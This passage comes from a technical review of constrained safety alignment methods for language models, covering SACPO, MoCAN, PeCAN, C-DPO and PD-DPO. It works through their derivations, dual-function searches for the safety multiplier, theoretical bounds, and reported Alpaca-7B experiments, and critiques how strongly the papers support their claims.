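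The last term doesn't depend on π, so the penalty for leaving π_r already includes the reward and the penalty for leaving π_ref. In the medical example, always refusing has a reward of 0, so its KL from π_r is the sum of its KL from π_ref (1.61 nats) and log Z_r (1.55), which is 3.16 nats.

Substituting this identity into the objective of the safety step gives

λE[g] − β KL(π‖π_r) = E[ r + λg ] − β KL(π‖π_ref) − β log Z_r(x).

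The left side is the safety step's objective multiplied by λ, and the right side is the joint objective minus a constant, so the two objectives rank all policies in the same order. If a network can represent only some policies, the best of them for the safety step is also the best for the joint problem, as long as π_r is exact. Training such a network with DPO's loss, rather than on the objective itself, can still produce a different policy, for the reasons given earlier.

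The identity also lets us state the constrained problem without λ. The best policy is the one with the smallest reverse KL from π_r among all policies that are safe enough. For the medical question, that KL is 0.37 nats, which equals the drop in the objective from 1.55 to 1.18 when the constraint is added. The best safe policy is 0.04 nats from π_ref, so the safety step here undoes much of what the reward step did.

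If a model π₁ gives every response a positive probability, tilting π_ref by the model's implicit reward, β log( π₁(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ), gives back π₁. Every such model is therefore the exact optimum for some reward, and a safety step that starts from it solves the constrained problem for that reward. This holds whether π₁ was trained with PPO, DPO or only supervised fine-tuning. Wachi and colleagues list the ability to realign published models as an advantage of SACPO, and Du and colleagues make the same point about their own method.

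A developer who downloads a reward-aligned model π₁ doesn't need to know its original reference policy or its β. The safety step produces a policy proportional to π₁ exp(g/w), and the developer only has to choose w = β/λ. But the model's implicit reward includes everything that distinguishes it from π_ref, including unwanted habits. If the model has already been trained for safety, its implicit reward also favours safe responses, and the new step adds to that preference.

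### Errors that carry over

If the reward step learns r + e instead of r, where e is an error that varies between responses, the final policy is proportional to π_ref exp((r + e + λg)/β). The safety data contain no information about e, so the safety step can't remove it. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.3 in favour of one response multiplies that response's odds against an accurately scored one by about 20, before and after the safety step.

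The earlier example of likelihood displacement illustrates this. Training only on comparisons of B with C produced (0.78, 0.17, 0.04), and would do so even if judges disliked the risky answer and its true reward was −3. If a developer then runs a perfect safety step with b = 0, one that can adjust each response freely, the result is (0.39, 0.43, 0.18). Its average safety is exactly 0, so the model meets the safety requirement but still gives the risky, disliked answer 39% of the time. With the true reward, the best policy would have been about (0.02, 0.78, 0.19), which has an average safety of 0.56 and needs no multiplier.

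Aligning for reward first gives the developer a chance to catch a mistaken reward, because they can generate responses from the intermediate model and have people judge their helpfulness before training for safety. Splitting the training doesn't cause the error, since training for reward and safety at once with the same mistaken reward would produce the same policy.

The safety step can also introduce errors. The safety comparisons are usually collected before π_r is trained, so they may include few of the responses that π_r favours, which are the ones that most need correcting.

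### Why the penalty has to be reverse KL

Wachi and colleagues remark that their theorem holds only for the reverse KL, because the proof uses exp(a + b) = exp(a) exp(b). The proof therefore doesn't carry over to other penalties, but the theorem could still hold for them. Settling this requires the general solution and a counterexample.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, worked out the optimum for the family of f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the ratio π/π_ref over responses from π_ref. With penalty weight β, the best policy for a reward r is

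π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) φ( (r(x, y) − κ(x) + α(x, y))/β ).

Here φ is the inverse of the derivative f′, and κ(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The term α(x, y) prevents negative probabilities and is zero wherever π* is positive. For the reverse KL, f(u) = u log u and φ(v) = exp(v − 1), so κ(x) factors out and the formula reduces to the tilted policy. For other divergences, κ(x) stays inside φ.

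Wang and colleagues looked for alternatives to the reverse KL because it tends to reduce the variety of a model's responses. They prove that DPO's derivation still works for an f-divergence if π_ref is always positive, f′ is invertible and f′ is undefined at zero. The reward then equals β f′(π*/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence meet these conditions, but the χ² divergence does not because it can reduce a probability to zero, which is why χPO adds a KL term.

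For the counterexample, take two equally likely responses with r = (1, 0), g = (0, 1) and λ = 1. The combined score is 1 for both, so a single joint step leaves the policy at (0.5, 0.5) under any of these penalties. Let the penalty be (β/2)χ², where χ² is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under π_ref. Then φ(v) = 1 + v, and as long as no probability would turn negative, a step from reference π_old with score s gives

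π(y) = π_old(y) × ( 1 + ( s(y) − average of s under π_old )/β ).

At β = 2, the reward step raises the first response to 0.5 × (1 + 0.5/2) = 0.625. The average safety of that policy is 0.375, so the safety step lowers the first response to 0.625 × (1 − 0.375/2) = 0.508. The policy doesn't return to 0.5. (Wang and colleagues also print a simpler formula that normalises by dividing by Z(x). It would give 0.6 instead of 0.625 after the reward step, which isn't the optimum.)

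| Penalty | After reward step | After safety step | One joint step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, β = 2 | (0.622, 0.378) | (0.500, 0.500) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| χ², β = 2 | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.508, 0.492) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Forward KL, β = 2 | (0.618, 0.382) | (0.493, 0.507) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| χ², β = 0.5 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The discrepancy is small at β = 2 but total at β = 0.5, where the χ² reward step removes the second response and the safety step can't restore it because its reference now gives that response zero probability. The order of the steps also matters, since training for safety first under χ² gives (0.492, 0.508) at β = 2 and (0, 1) at β = 0.5. Two steps match one for every choice of r and g only if φ turns sums into products. Among continuous functions, only exponentials do that, and they give the reverse KL.

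With other divergences, the developer can still do constrained training in a single joint step by maximising r + λg minus the chosen penalty against the original π_ref and searching for λ as before. Strong duality still holds under the Slater condition because every f-divergence is convex in π.

A stepwise version is also possible if the safety step keeps the original reference. Du and colleagues write their loss for the safety data in terms of three policies: π, π_r and π_ref. With the reverse KL, π_ref cancels and the loss is identical to SACPO's, apart from their use of costs in place of safety scores. For the divergences that Wang and colleagues' theorem covers, one can derive a similar loss from

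λg(x, y) = β f′( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − β f′( π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + constant.

Here π_ref doesn't cancel, so training needs all three models in memory.

### Bounds on lost reward and safety

Wachi and colleagues also bound how far SACPO's result can fall short when the data are limited. They assume that r and g are linear functions of the same known features, roughly as if training changed only the last layer of a network. With high probability, the error in each response's estimated reward is at most e_r(x, y), and the error in its estimated safety is at most e_g(x, y). Both bounds shrink as the data contain more responses with similar features.

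Let λ* be the right multiplier, λ̂ the one the developer uses, and B a limit on the size of the scores. Define

Γ(x, y) = e_r(x, y) + λ* e_g(x, y) + |λ* − λ̂| B.

If the policy's estimated average safety is at least b, its true average falls short of b by at most

E[ e_g exp(2Γ/β) ],

and its objective falls short of the best safe policy's by at most

−λ*b + E[ (e_r + λ̂B) exp(2Γ/β) ] + β log E[ exp(Γ/β) ].

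The averages are taken over responses from the best safe policy, so the data need to cover only those responses. The drawback is the exponential, in which errors in the reward, the safety score and the multiplier are all divided by β.

In the medical example, if every reward and safety error is at most 0.1 and λ̂ is exact, the bound on the safety shortfall is 0.15 at β = 1. At β = 0.1, where the right multiplier is about 0.75, the bound is 3.3, which is more than the largest possible shortfall of 1. With B = 2, an error of 0.1 in λ multiplies the safety bound by 1.5 at β = 1 and by 55 at β = 0.1. The guarantee therefore provides little assurance at the low penalty weights that developers normally use.

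The reward bound is loose even when the estimates are perfect and λ̂ = λ*. The true loss is then zero, but the bound equals λ*(B − b). For the medical question at β = 1, the bound is at least 2.1, which is more than the best safe policy's objective value of 1.18. The safety bound, by contrast, shrinks to zero as the safety estimates become exact.

Du and colleagues object that the gap between λ* and λ̂ can be unbounded, which is true only in the sense that no single bound holds for all problems. The gap is bounded for any given problem, because Wachi and colleagues restrict λ̂ to the range that the Slater condition allows for λ*, but that range grows without limit as the safest policy's margin over b shrinks.

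The proof also has a gap, because one step assumes that responses with more uncertain scores on one measure are never less uncertain overall. This can fail when the helpfulness and safety datasets cover different responses, which SACPO explicitly allows. The proof then supports only a looser bound, which replaces the single average with a product of two averages and still depends exponentially on Γ/β.

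Two further assumptions limit what the theorems guarantee about a trained model. The safety theorem assumes that the developer has already checked the estimated average safety against b, but the developer can't do this with comparisons alone because they don't determine the zero point of the safety score. Both theorems also assume that training finds the exact tilted policy for the estimated scores. They cover errors from limited data but not from incomplete optimisation, and DPO usually stops far from its optimum.

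### The experiments with Alpaca-7B

Wachi and colleagues started from the same reproduction of Alpaca-7B as Safe RLHF and trained on the PKU-SafeRLHF data. They tried DPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from labels marking single responses as desirable or undesirable. When they aligned for helpfulness first, they set β = 0.1 for that step, then tried penalty weights β/λ from 0.01 to 0.1 (λ from 10 to 1) for the safety step. Each step took about an hour on eight A100 GPUs.

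GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those of the supervised starting model. It judged helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts from AlpacaEval and safety on 83 red-team prompts, designed to provoke unsafe responses, from the Safe RLHF study. The researchers used separate prompts for each quality because GPT-4 had tended to rate safe models as more helpful than people did when it judged both on red-team prompts.

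The baselines were the three models that the Safe RLHF team released, one from each round of training. The first is the fairest comparison because it used the same data as SACPO. The table shows win rates against the starting model, averaged over three GPT-4 evaluations of the same responses.

| Training | Penalty weight in last step | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, first version | not comparable | 59.6% | 69.2% |
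| DPO, helpfulness only | 0.1 | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| DPO, safety only | 0.01 | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| DPO helpfulness, DPO safety | 0.1 | 73.1% | 57.2% |
| DPO helpfulness, DPO safety | 0.05 | 72.2% | 69.7% |
| DPO helpfulness, DPO safety | 0.025 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| DPO helpfulness, DPO safety | 0.01 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| KTO helpfulness, DPO safety | 0.025 | 72.5% | 78.9% |
| KTO helpfulness, DPO safety | 0.01 | 59.5% | 85.6% |

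Lowering the safety penalty weight mostly made the model safer but less helpful, as the theory predicts. With DPO in both steps and a weight of 0.025, SACPO scored 8.9 points higher than Safe RLHF on helpfulness and 11.3 points higher on safety. At 0.1 it was more helpful but less safe, so its advantage depends on the choice of weight.

Much of the gain in safety came from DPO itself. DPO trained on safety alone was already 11.9 points safer than Safe RLHF and about as helpful. With the weight at 0.025, the reward step added 8 points of helpfulness at nearly the same level of safety. With the weight at 0.01, it added only about 2 points, because a multiplier of 10 leaves the reward little influence.

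Wachi and colleagues report small standard deviations, usually about one percentage point or less, and take them as statistical support for their main claims. But these deviations measure only how much GPT-4's verdicts varied when it judged the same responses again. With 83 prompts, a win rate of 75% has a standard error of nearly 5 points from the choice of prompts alone, and variation between training runs would add to that. The lead over Safe RLHF is probably real, but differences of a few points between SACPO's variants could be noise.

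Wachi and colleagues found the same pattern in two other models, Llama 2 7B trained on Anthropic's dialogue data and Pythia 6.9B trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. In both cases, helpfulness training alone made the model considerably less safe, and the safety step then made it safer than it had been at the start. The safety step slightly reduced Llama 2's helpfulness and slightly increased Pythia's.

### Where stepwise training failed

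KTO worked well for the reward step but badly for the safety step. After DPO raised helpfulness to 79.2%, KTO safety training lowered it to between 47.9% and 66.0%, and the safety win rate ended between 45.4% and 53.0%, close to where it began. Wachi and colleagues guess that KTO is unsuited to safety and leave the reason to future work. They used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes for both algorithms, so poor tuning could also explain the result.

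The theory treats the two positions differently. Any model can serve as the starting point of the safety step, so KTO's success in the reward step fits the identity derived above. The safety step itself, however, has to produce π_r tilted by exp(λg/β). Wachi and colleagues write that their change of reference and penalty weight is valid for KTO too, but KTO's loss doesn't have this optimum. Let z be a response's implicit reward minus KTO's reference point, which is the penalty weight times the current KL. If a share p of labels call the response desirable and both kinds of label count equally, the expected loss is

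p + (1 − 2p) σ(z).

With the reference point held fixed, KTO's expected loss keeps falling as z grows whenever p is above one half, whether p is 51% or 99%. KTO therefore pushes the policy towards extremes instead of a finite tilt. This rules out the theoretical guarantee, but it doesn't explain why safety barely improved.

The order of the steps also mattered in one case. Training with DPO for safety first and then for helpfulness, each with a weight of 0.01, produced a model with win rates of 42.8% for helpfulness and 69.6% for safety. The helpfulness step had lowered helpfulness by about 18 points and safety by about 11. An exact reward step can't lower the average reward, so something went wrong in the training. Wachi and colleagues suggest limited capacity or optimisation error as possible causes. The safety figure also varied by 7.4 points between GPT-4's evaluations, far more than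 for any other model.

This failure isn't a clean test of order, because no run that started with helpfulness had the same pair of weights. The theory predicts equal results only when each score keeps its own weight. Just one pair of runs meets that condition, with a weight of 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.01 for safety:

| Order | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, then safety | 62.7% | 79.3% |
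| Safety, then helpfulness | 67.2% | 80.7% |

(The paper's results give the second run's helpfulness weight as 0.05, but its list of settings implies 0.1.) The differences are small enough to be due to the choice of prompts. The experiments that fairly test the claim about order are therefore consistent with it. The failure at 0.01 for both scores suggests that very weak penalties cause problems.

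### What competing methods report

Later papers proposing alternatives to SACPO have criticised it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) tested its own method, CS-RLHF, against SACPO on 1,172 prompts. SACPO accumulated 20.4% more regret on a combined measure of helpfulness and safety, and its average reward score was about 0.43, compared with 0.62 for CS-RLHF. The gap in reward is better evidence than the gap in regret, because the reward model came from Safe RLHF, while the combined measure used CS-RLHF's own cost model and the same safety weight of 20 as its training.

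*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counts SACPO's multiple stages as a drawback and derives a family of losses that need only one. The optimal policy for each loss is proportional to π_ref exp((r − Cs)/β), where s is 1 for unsafe responses and 0 for safe ones. This is the familiar tilt with g = −s and λ = C, so two exact SACPO steps could reach the same policy. With a logistic loss, the method adds C(s_w − s_l) to DPO's margin to account for the safety penalty while the policy learns from helpfulness comparisons.

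Training in a single stage avoids relying on an intermediate model that may not be fully trained, but it requires safety labels for the same responses that judges compared for helpfulness. SACPO can use unrelated datasets for helpfulness and safety. A large C also makes single-stage training unstable, so in practice Nguyen and colleagues reorder and drop pairs as SafeDPO does, and keep a moderate C in the loss.

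Du and colleagues report that their method outperforms SACPO and does about as well as P-SACPO, a variant that merges models to adjust the balance between helpfulness and safety. Their loss for the safety data is the same as SACPO's when both use DPO, so the improvement over SACPO can't come from a better way of combining the two scores. It more likely comes from the multiplier λ, which SACPO sets before the safety step begins and Du and colleagues' method adjusts during training.

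## Finding the weight on the safety constraint

SACPO reaches the best safe policy only if the developer supplies the right multiplier λ, which the preference data don't contain. The developer can find λ by minimising the dual function. Because the function's formula involves only the reference policy and the two scores, this avoids the slow process of training a model for each candidate λ and measuring its safety.

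### A formula for the dual function

For a fixed λ, the dual function D(λ) is the highest value of E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) + λ(E[g] − b). This is the usual reverse-KL problem with r + λg as the score, minus the constant λb. The best value of that problem for one prompt is β log Z, and Z is an average over responses from the reference policy. Therefore

D(λ) = E_x[ β log E_ref[ exp( (r + λg)/β ) ] ] − λb,

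where the outer average runs over prompts and the inner one over reference responses. Differentiating gives

D′(λ) = E_x[ E_ref[ g exp( (r + λg)/β ) ] / E_ref[ exp( (r + λg)/β ) ] ] − b.

The fraction is the average of g under π_λ, the tilted policy for the score r + λg. So the slope of the dual function is that policy's average safety minus b. A negative slope means the policy is too unsafe and λ should rise. If the slope is positive at λ = 0, the constraint changes nothing and the right multiplier is zero.

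Increasing λ slightly changes π_λ(y) at the rate π_λ(y)( g(y) − E[g] )/β. Multiplying by g(y) and adding up over responses gives the curvature:

D″(λ) = E_x[ Var(g) ]/β,

where each variance is taken over the responses of π_λ to a single prompt. Variances can't be negative, so D is convex, and a search that follows the slope downhill can't get stuck in a false minimum. With several prompts, the curvature averages the variances within each prompt, and differences between prompts add nothing. In the earlier mix of medical and egg questions, every answer about eggs has a safety of 1, so the egg question contributes no curvature.

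For the medical question alone, with β = 1 and b = 0, Newton's method finds the minimum in a few steps. It starts at λ = 0 and repeatedly subtracts the slope divided by the curvature:

| λ | Policy (A, B, C) | Slope | Curvature | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.78, 0.17, 0.04) | −0.66 | 0.44 | 1.550 |
| 1.49 | (0.24, 0.50, 0.26) | 0.26 | 0.56 | 1.234 |
| 1.01 | (0.41, 0.42, 0.17) | −0.04 | 0.69 | 1.177 |
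| 1.06 | (0.39, 0.43, 0.18) | 0.00 | 0.68 | 1.176 |

At λ ≈ 1.06 the slope is zero, so the policy meets the requirement exactly. The search used only the reference probabilities and the scores.

### MoCAN: one search, then one training run

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, turned this formula into a training method. (They are not the Huang and colleagues who introduced χPO.) Their model-based version, MoCAN, assumes that the developer already has a reward model and a safety model. It requires the policy's average safety to exceed the reference policy's by a margin δ, which amounts to setting b to the reference average plus δ. The method has three steps:

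1. Draw many responses to each prompt from π_ref and score them for helpfulness and safety.
2. Minimise the dual function on these scores by gradient descent, setting λ to zero whenever a step would make it negative.
3. Label pairs of responses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities computed from r + λg, then run DPO once on those labels.

For the second step, suppose the sampled responses to a prompt have scores r_i and g_i. The estimated average safety of π_λ for that prompt is Σ w_i g_i, where the weights w_i are proportional to exp((r_i + λg_i)/β). To try another λ, β or δ, the developer only has to recompute the weights on the same scored responses.

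The estimate is biased when there are few responses per prompt. With one response, its weight is always 1, so raising λ never appears to improve safety and the search increases λ without limit. More responses reduce the bias, but even with 128, the weights can't represent a distribution whose KL divergence from equal weighting exceeds log 128, or about 4.9 nats. At β = 0.1, a lead of 0.5 in r + λg makes one response count 148 times as much as another, so a few responses can dominate the estimate. Huang and colleagues found that λ came out too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for large margins. λ stabilised with about 600 prompts, so they advise focusing more on the number of responses than the number of prompts.

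The MoCAN experiments used the same reproduction of Alpaca-7B as the Safe RLHF and SACPO experiments, with β = 0.1. The dual function was estimated from 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. A model was trained for each of eight values of λ, and its safety was measured on the test prompts. The public Safe RLHF reward and cost models supplied the scores.

| λ | Predicted gain in average safety | Measured gain, 95% interval |
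|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within the measured interval, one of them at its edge. In the other two cases, the trained model was safer than predicted. This is a surprisingly good match, given that DPO usually stops far from its optimum. But a policy can have the predicted average safety and still differ from the tilted policy in many other ways. The same cost model produced the prediction, the training labels and the measurement, so the test doesn't show that people would see the same improvement.

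The predictions also illustrate the curvature formula. Between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, the predicted gain rises by about 6.5 per unit of λ. Multiplying by β gives an average within-prompt variance of about 0.65. Between λ = 1.25 and λ = 2, the variance is about 0.11. Once unsafe responses are rare, little variation in safety remains, so raising λ further has less effect.

In comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo, MoCAN was safer at any given level of helpfulness than the first Safe RLHF model or DPO trained on one of the two goals. Training took about 15 hours per model on one 48 GB A6000 GPU. Huang and colleagues say that their methods save at least 25% of the running time, but they compare their 15 hours with the 20 hours that a different constrained RLHF paper reported on a faster GPU. They estimated Safe RLHF's time instead of measuring it.

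### PeCAN: trained models as scores

A developer with only human comparisons can use PeCAN, the preference-based version. It starts with two separate DPO runs from π_ref, one on the helpfulness comparisons and one on the safety comparisons. The resulting models, π_r and π_g, provide the scores

s_r = β log( π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) and s_g = β log( π_g(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ).

If both runs reach their optimum, these equal r and g up to a constant for each prompt. These constants cancel because the constraint compares the policy with π_ref. The only missing quantity is the average of s_g under π_ref, which by the definition of the KL divergence is −β KL(π_ref‖π_g). This is the forward KL, and it can be estimated from reference responses. PeCAN therefore chooses λ to minimise

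E_x[ β log E_ref[ exp( (s_r + λs_g)/β ) ] ] + λ( β KL(π_ref‖π_g) − δ ).

For the medical question at β = 1, the safety model's scores are (−1.20, 0.30, 0.80), all 0.20 below the true values. Adding the KL divergence of 0.35 to each score gives (−0.85, 0.65, 1.15), which is each response's true safety minus the reference policy's average safety of −0.15. Setting δ = 0.15 then gives λ = 1.06, as before.

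Finally, PeCAN labels pairs using s_r + λs_g and runs DPO from π_ref a third time, so it trains three language models. Existing aligned models can replace the first two, but only if the developer knows the β used to train each one. SACPO's safety step doesn't need that information.

The scores must also have the right scale. Suppose DPO trains for too long on one-off judgements and makes every safety log-ratio twice as large as it should be. Requiring an improvement of 0.15 in these scores then produces a true improvement of only 0.075, so the policy seems to meet the constraint but has an average safety of −0.075. Huang and colleagues did not test whether PeCAN achieves its chosen margin, because PeCAN has no separate safety model to measure with. PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN in the GPT-4 Turbo comparisons, and they attribute this mainly to inaccurate log-ratios from the first two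 models.

### What one-shot dualisation guarantees

Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for estimated scores. Let ε² bound the mean squared error in the difference between two reference responses' safety scores, and let C be the coverage coefficient defined earlier, which is the average of π/π_ref under the final policy. The policy then misses the required improvement by at most

(1 + √C) ε/√2.

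In the medical example, the best safe policy has C = 1.08, so the shortfall is at most 1.44ε. The guarantee can be much weaker at low β. If the combined score has a range of 1 and β is 0.1, C can reach about 5,500, which raises the bound to about 53ε. The bound on lost reward has a similar form.

Du and colleagues object that the theorem assumes the true best policy also meets the constraint under the estimated safety scores, which is hard to verify. The assumption is fragile because, when the constraint binds, the best policy lies exactly on the boundary, and even a tiny error in the wrong direction makes it appear unsafe. However, the proof uses the assumption only to bound the lost reward, so the safety bound holds without it.

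The paper's analysis of the search for λ also contains a small error. It bounds the dual function's curvature by G/β, where G is the largest absolute safety score. The curvature depends on the variance of the safety score, which can be as high as G², so the general bound is G²/β. When G is above 1, the step size used in the proof can be too large, but the search still converges with smaller steps.

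A more important limitation is that the dual formula assumes the trained policy matches the tilted policy exactly. The earlier network, which represents only how detailed a response is, has an average safety of about −0.07 instead of 0 when it maximises the weighted objective at λ = 1.06. Meeting the requirement takes λ ≈ 1.18, which gives the policy (0.42, 0.32, 0.26). This difference can't be calculated from reference samples alone, because it depends on what the network can represent.

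### Training repeatedly and adjusting λ

The developer can avoid that problem by training a model for the current λ, measuring its average safety, and updating

λ ← max( 0, λ + α(b − average safety) ),

where α is a step size. If training is exact, this is gradient descent on the dual function. Constrained DPO (C-DPO), which Liu, Sun and Zheng introduced in 2024, works in roughly this way. It trains a reward model and a cost model, uses them to relabel pairs according to the weighted score, runs DPO, and then adjusts λ. It therefore trains three models, and Du and colleagues list it among the methods without a guarantee for the final policy.

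Each update of λ requires another DPO run and a new batch of responses. In the medical example at β = 1, starting from λ = 0 with α = 1, the successive values of λ are 0.66, 0.94, 1.02, 1.05 and 1.06. One-shot dualisation finds the same λ without training a model.

Huang and colleagues also point out that C-DPO's update lacks the max with zero. Without it, λ can become negative, which rewards the policy for being unsafe. This would happen in the earlier mix of equally common medical and egg questions, because the policy trained for helpfulness alone has an average safety of 0.17, already above b = 0.

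The step size has to suit β, because the curvature is proportional to 1/β. For the medical question at β = 0.1, a step size of 1 never settles, even when every training run is exact. The multiplier ends up cycling through three values:

| λ | Probability of risky answer A | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 97% | −0.95 |
| 1.42 | below 0.01% | 0.52 |
| 0.91 | 4% | 0.44 |

A smaller step size, such as 0.1, converges to the right multiplier of about 0.75.

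Iterative dual alignment also alternates between training a policy and updating λ. Zhang, Li and colleagues introduced it at NeurIPS 2025 as a repeated version of one-shot dualisation, and Du and colleagues call it CAID. It needs a reward model, a cost model and the policy, and its theory focuses on the gap that arises because a network cannot represent every distribution. The guarantee assumes that this gap is bounded and that the dual function is strongly convex, in addition to the Slater condition and Bradley–Terry preferences. The method addresses the network's limits directly, but it takes a lot of compute because each update of λ requires training the policy close to its optimum again. Each of these runs is also only approximate, because training a network is not a convex problem.

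### Primal-dual DPO

Du and colleagues propose a method that repeats only the safety step. Their algorithm, PD-DPO, first trains a reward-aligned model π_r with DPO. For each λ, it then trains π on the safety comparisons with the loss

−log σ( (1/λ)[ β log( π_r(y_u)/π_ref(y_u) ) − β log( π(y_u)/π_ref(y_u) ) − β log( π_r(y_s)/π_ref(y_s) ) + β log( π(y_s)/π_ref(y_s) ) ] ),

where y_s is the safer response and y_u the less safe one, and the prompt is left out for brevity. The formula looks new, but π_ref cancels. The first two terms combine into −β log( π(y_u)/π_r(y_u) ), and the last two into β log( π(y_s)/π_r(y_s) ). The loss is therefore

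−log σ( (β/λ) log( π(y_s)/π_r(y_s) ) − (β/λ) log( π(y_u)/π_r(y_u) ) ).

This is the ordinary DPO loss with π_r as the reference policy and β/λ as the penalty weight, which is the same as SACPO's safety step. PD-DPO adds a rule for updating λ and an analysis of that rule.

Updating λ requires the policy's average safety score, but comparisons only determine differences between scores. PD-DPO samples N responses from the current policy and asks annotators M times whether each one is safe. It assumes they call a response safe with probability σ(g), where g is the response's safety score. If a share q of the labels for a response are "safe", its estimated score is log( q/(1 − q) ), and the algorithm averages these estimates over the N responses. It then changes λ in proportion to how far the average falls short of the required level, keeping λ between zero and an upper limit.

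The estimate breaks down if all the labels for one response agree, because the logarithm is then infinite. With ten labels, a response with g = 2 has a 28% chance of being labelled "safe" all ten times. The proof rules this out by implicitly requiring a large M. The requirement covers every possible response, including those never sampled, so for safety scores between −2 and 2 and the 10^113 strings discussed earlier, M must be more than 18,000 labels per response.

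The main theorem bounds both the lost reward and the constraint violation by a term that shrinks as 1/√K over K rounds, plus errors from the labels and comparisons. The comparison errors include a factor of about the square root of the number of possible prompt–response pairs. The theorem therefore shows that the method works with unlimited data, but the bound is of little use at realistic dataset sizes. An online version collects new comparisons and changes the loss to favour responses that the data cover poorly. Its bound no longer depends on how well the original dataset covers the responses, but still depends on the number of possible pairs.

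PD-DPO trains two kinds of model, π_r and the final policy. Du and colleagues present this as an advantage over MoCAN, C-DPO and Safe RLHF, which need three. The advantage disappears if reward and safety models are already available, as they were for MoCAN's experiments. The full PD-DPO algorithm also trains the final policy once for every value of λ.

### Does updating λ help in practice?

Running the full algorithm with human labels would have been expensive, so Du and colleagues fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4 in most of their experiments. A variant, PD-DPO-adaLag, started from the λ = 2 model and ran for 20 more steps, with a public cost model in place of the annotators. All the models they compared were fine-tuned from the Alpaca-7B reproduction on PKU-SafeRLHF data. They trained PeCAN and SafeDPO with the published code and used the released SACPO and Safe RLHF models.

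The public Safe RLHF reward and cost models scored the responses. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, the versions with λ fixed at 2 or more beat PeCAN, SafeDPO and SACPO, but not the third-round Safe RLHF model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit false answers, PD-DPO beat every other method.

PD-DPO's lead over SACPO is little evidence about the effect of updating λ, because the versions with fixed λ also beat SACPO. The SACPO model used β = 0.1 and β/λ = 0.025, so its λ was 4. PD-DPO with λ = 4 has the same loss and the same target, so any difference between these two models must come from chance or from how they were trained. PD-DPO used a higher learning rate and smaller batches.

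Du and colleagues write that adjusting λ significantly improved on the model with λ fixed at 2. Their published scores make this hard to believe. Both parts of the table below use the same test prompts and scoring models, and higher scores are better. The cost limit, written −b in the notation used here, is the highest average cost the policy may have.

| Version | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
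| Fixed λ = 3 | 10.60 | 0.14 |
| Fixed λ = 3, 1% of helpfulness data | 12.12 | −0.69 |
| Adjusted λ, cost limit 1.4 | 2.47 | −12.34 |
| Adjusted λ, cost limit 1.495 | −3.05 | −9.96 |
| Adjusted λ, cost limit 1.5 | −4.54 | −4.26 |
| Adjusted λ, cost limit 1.6 | −5.63 | 1.66 |

Du and colleagues chose the limit of 1.495 for their main results, but at that setting the adjusted model scores far below the fixed λ = 3 model on both measures. Raising the limit by just 0.005 increases helpfulness by 5.7 points, an implausibly large change which suggests that the short runs are unstable or that the table contains an error. A limit of 1.495 is also lenient, since under the paper's own label model, annotators would call a response with that cost unsafe 82% of the time.

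The model in the second row used only 1% of the helpfulness comparisons, about 270, in its reward step, yet its helpfulness fell by just 0.83 points. At λ = 3, the amount of data used in the reward step seems to have made little difference.

### Guarantees for the last model

PD-DPO's theorem applies to a policy picked at random from all K rounds, but a developer normally deploys the last one. The difference matters in the three-value cycle above. Because λ returns to its starting value, the average safety of the three policies is zero, so a random choice among them meets b = 0 on average. But one of the three gives the risky answer 97% of the time, and a random choice has a one-in-three chance of picking it. In PD-DPO's theory, the steps get smaller as K grows, which makes such large swings less likely.

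Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, study how to make the last round reliable. They treat Safe RLHF, C-DPO, PD-DPO, CAID and one-shot dualisation as versions of one procedure that alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ from an estimate of average safety. The methods differ in how far they train the policy before updating λ.

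The paper uses a game with no KL penalty to show how the last round can fail. One player changes u to raise the product uv, and the other changes v to lower it. Each update moves the point (u, v) at right angles to the line joining it to the solution (0, 0), so the point spirals outwards. With a step size of 0.1, its distance from the solution grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps.

This example exaggerates the danger for alignment. With the reverse-KL penalty, each λ has a single best policy. If training reaches that policy every time, small steps on λ converge, as in the medical example. The risk is greater in methods like Safe RLHF, where λ changes while the policy is only partly trained.

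The proposed remedy is an optimistic update, which predicts the next policy and multiplier before making the real change. Each round has two parts:

1. Starting from the stored policy and λ, compute a predicted policy using the previous round's predicted λ, and a predicted λ using the previous round's predicted policy.
2. Return to the stored policy and λ, and update each one using the new prediction of the other.

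Both policy updates add a second penalty, η KL(π‖π̂), for moving away from the stored policy π̂. The result has a simple form:

π is proportional to π_ref^(β/(β+η)) × π̂^(η/(β+η)) × exp( (r + λg)/(β + η) ).

Each update moves the policy's log-probabilities, up to a constant, a fraction β/(β + η) of the way from those of π̂ to those of the exact tilted policy for λ. The changes to λ are damped similarly.

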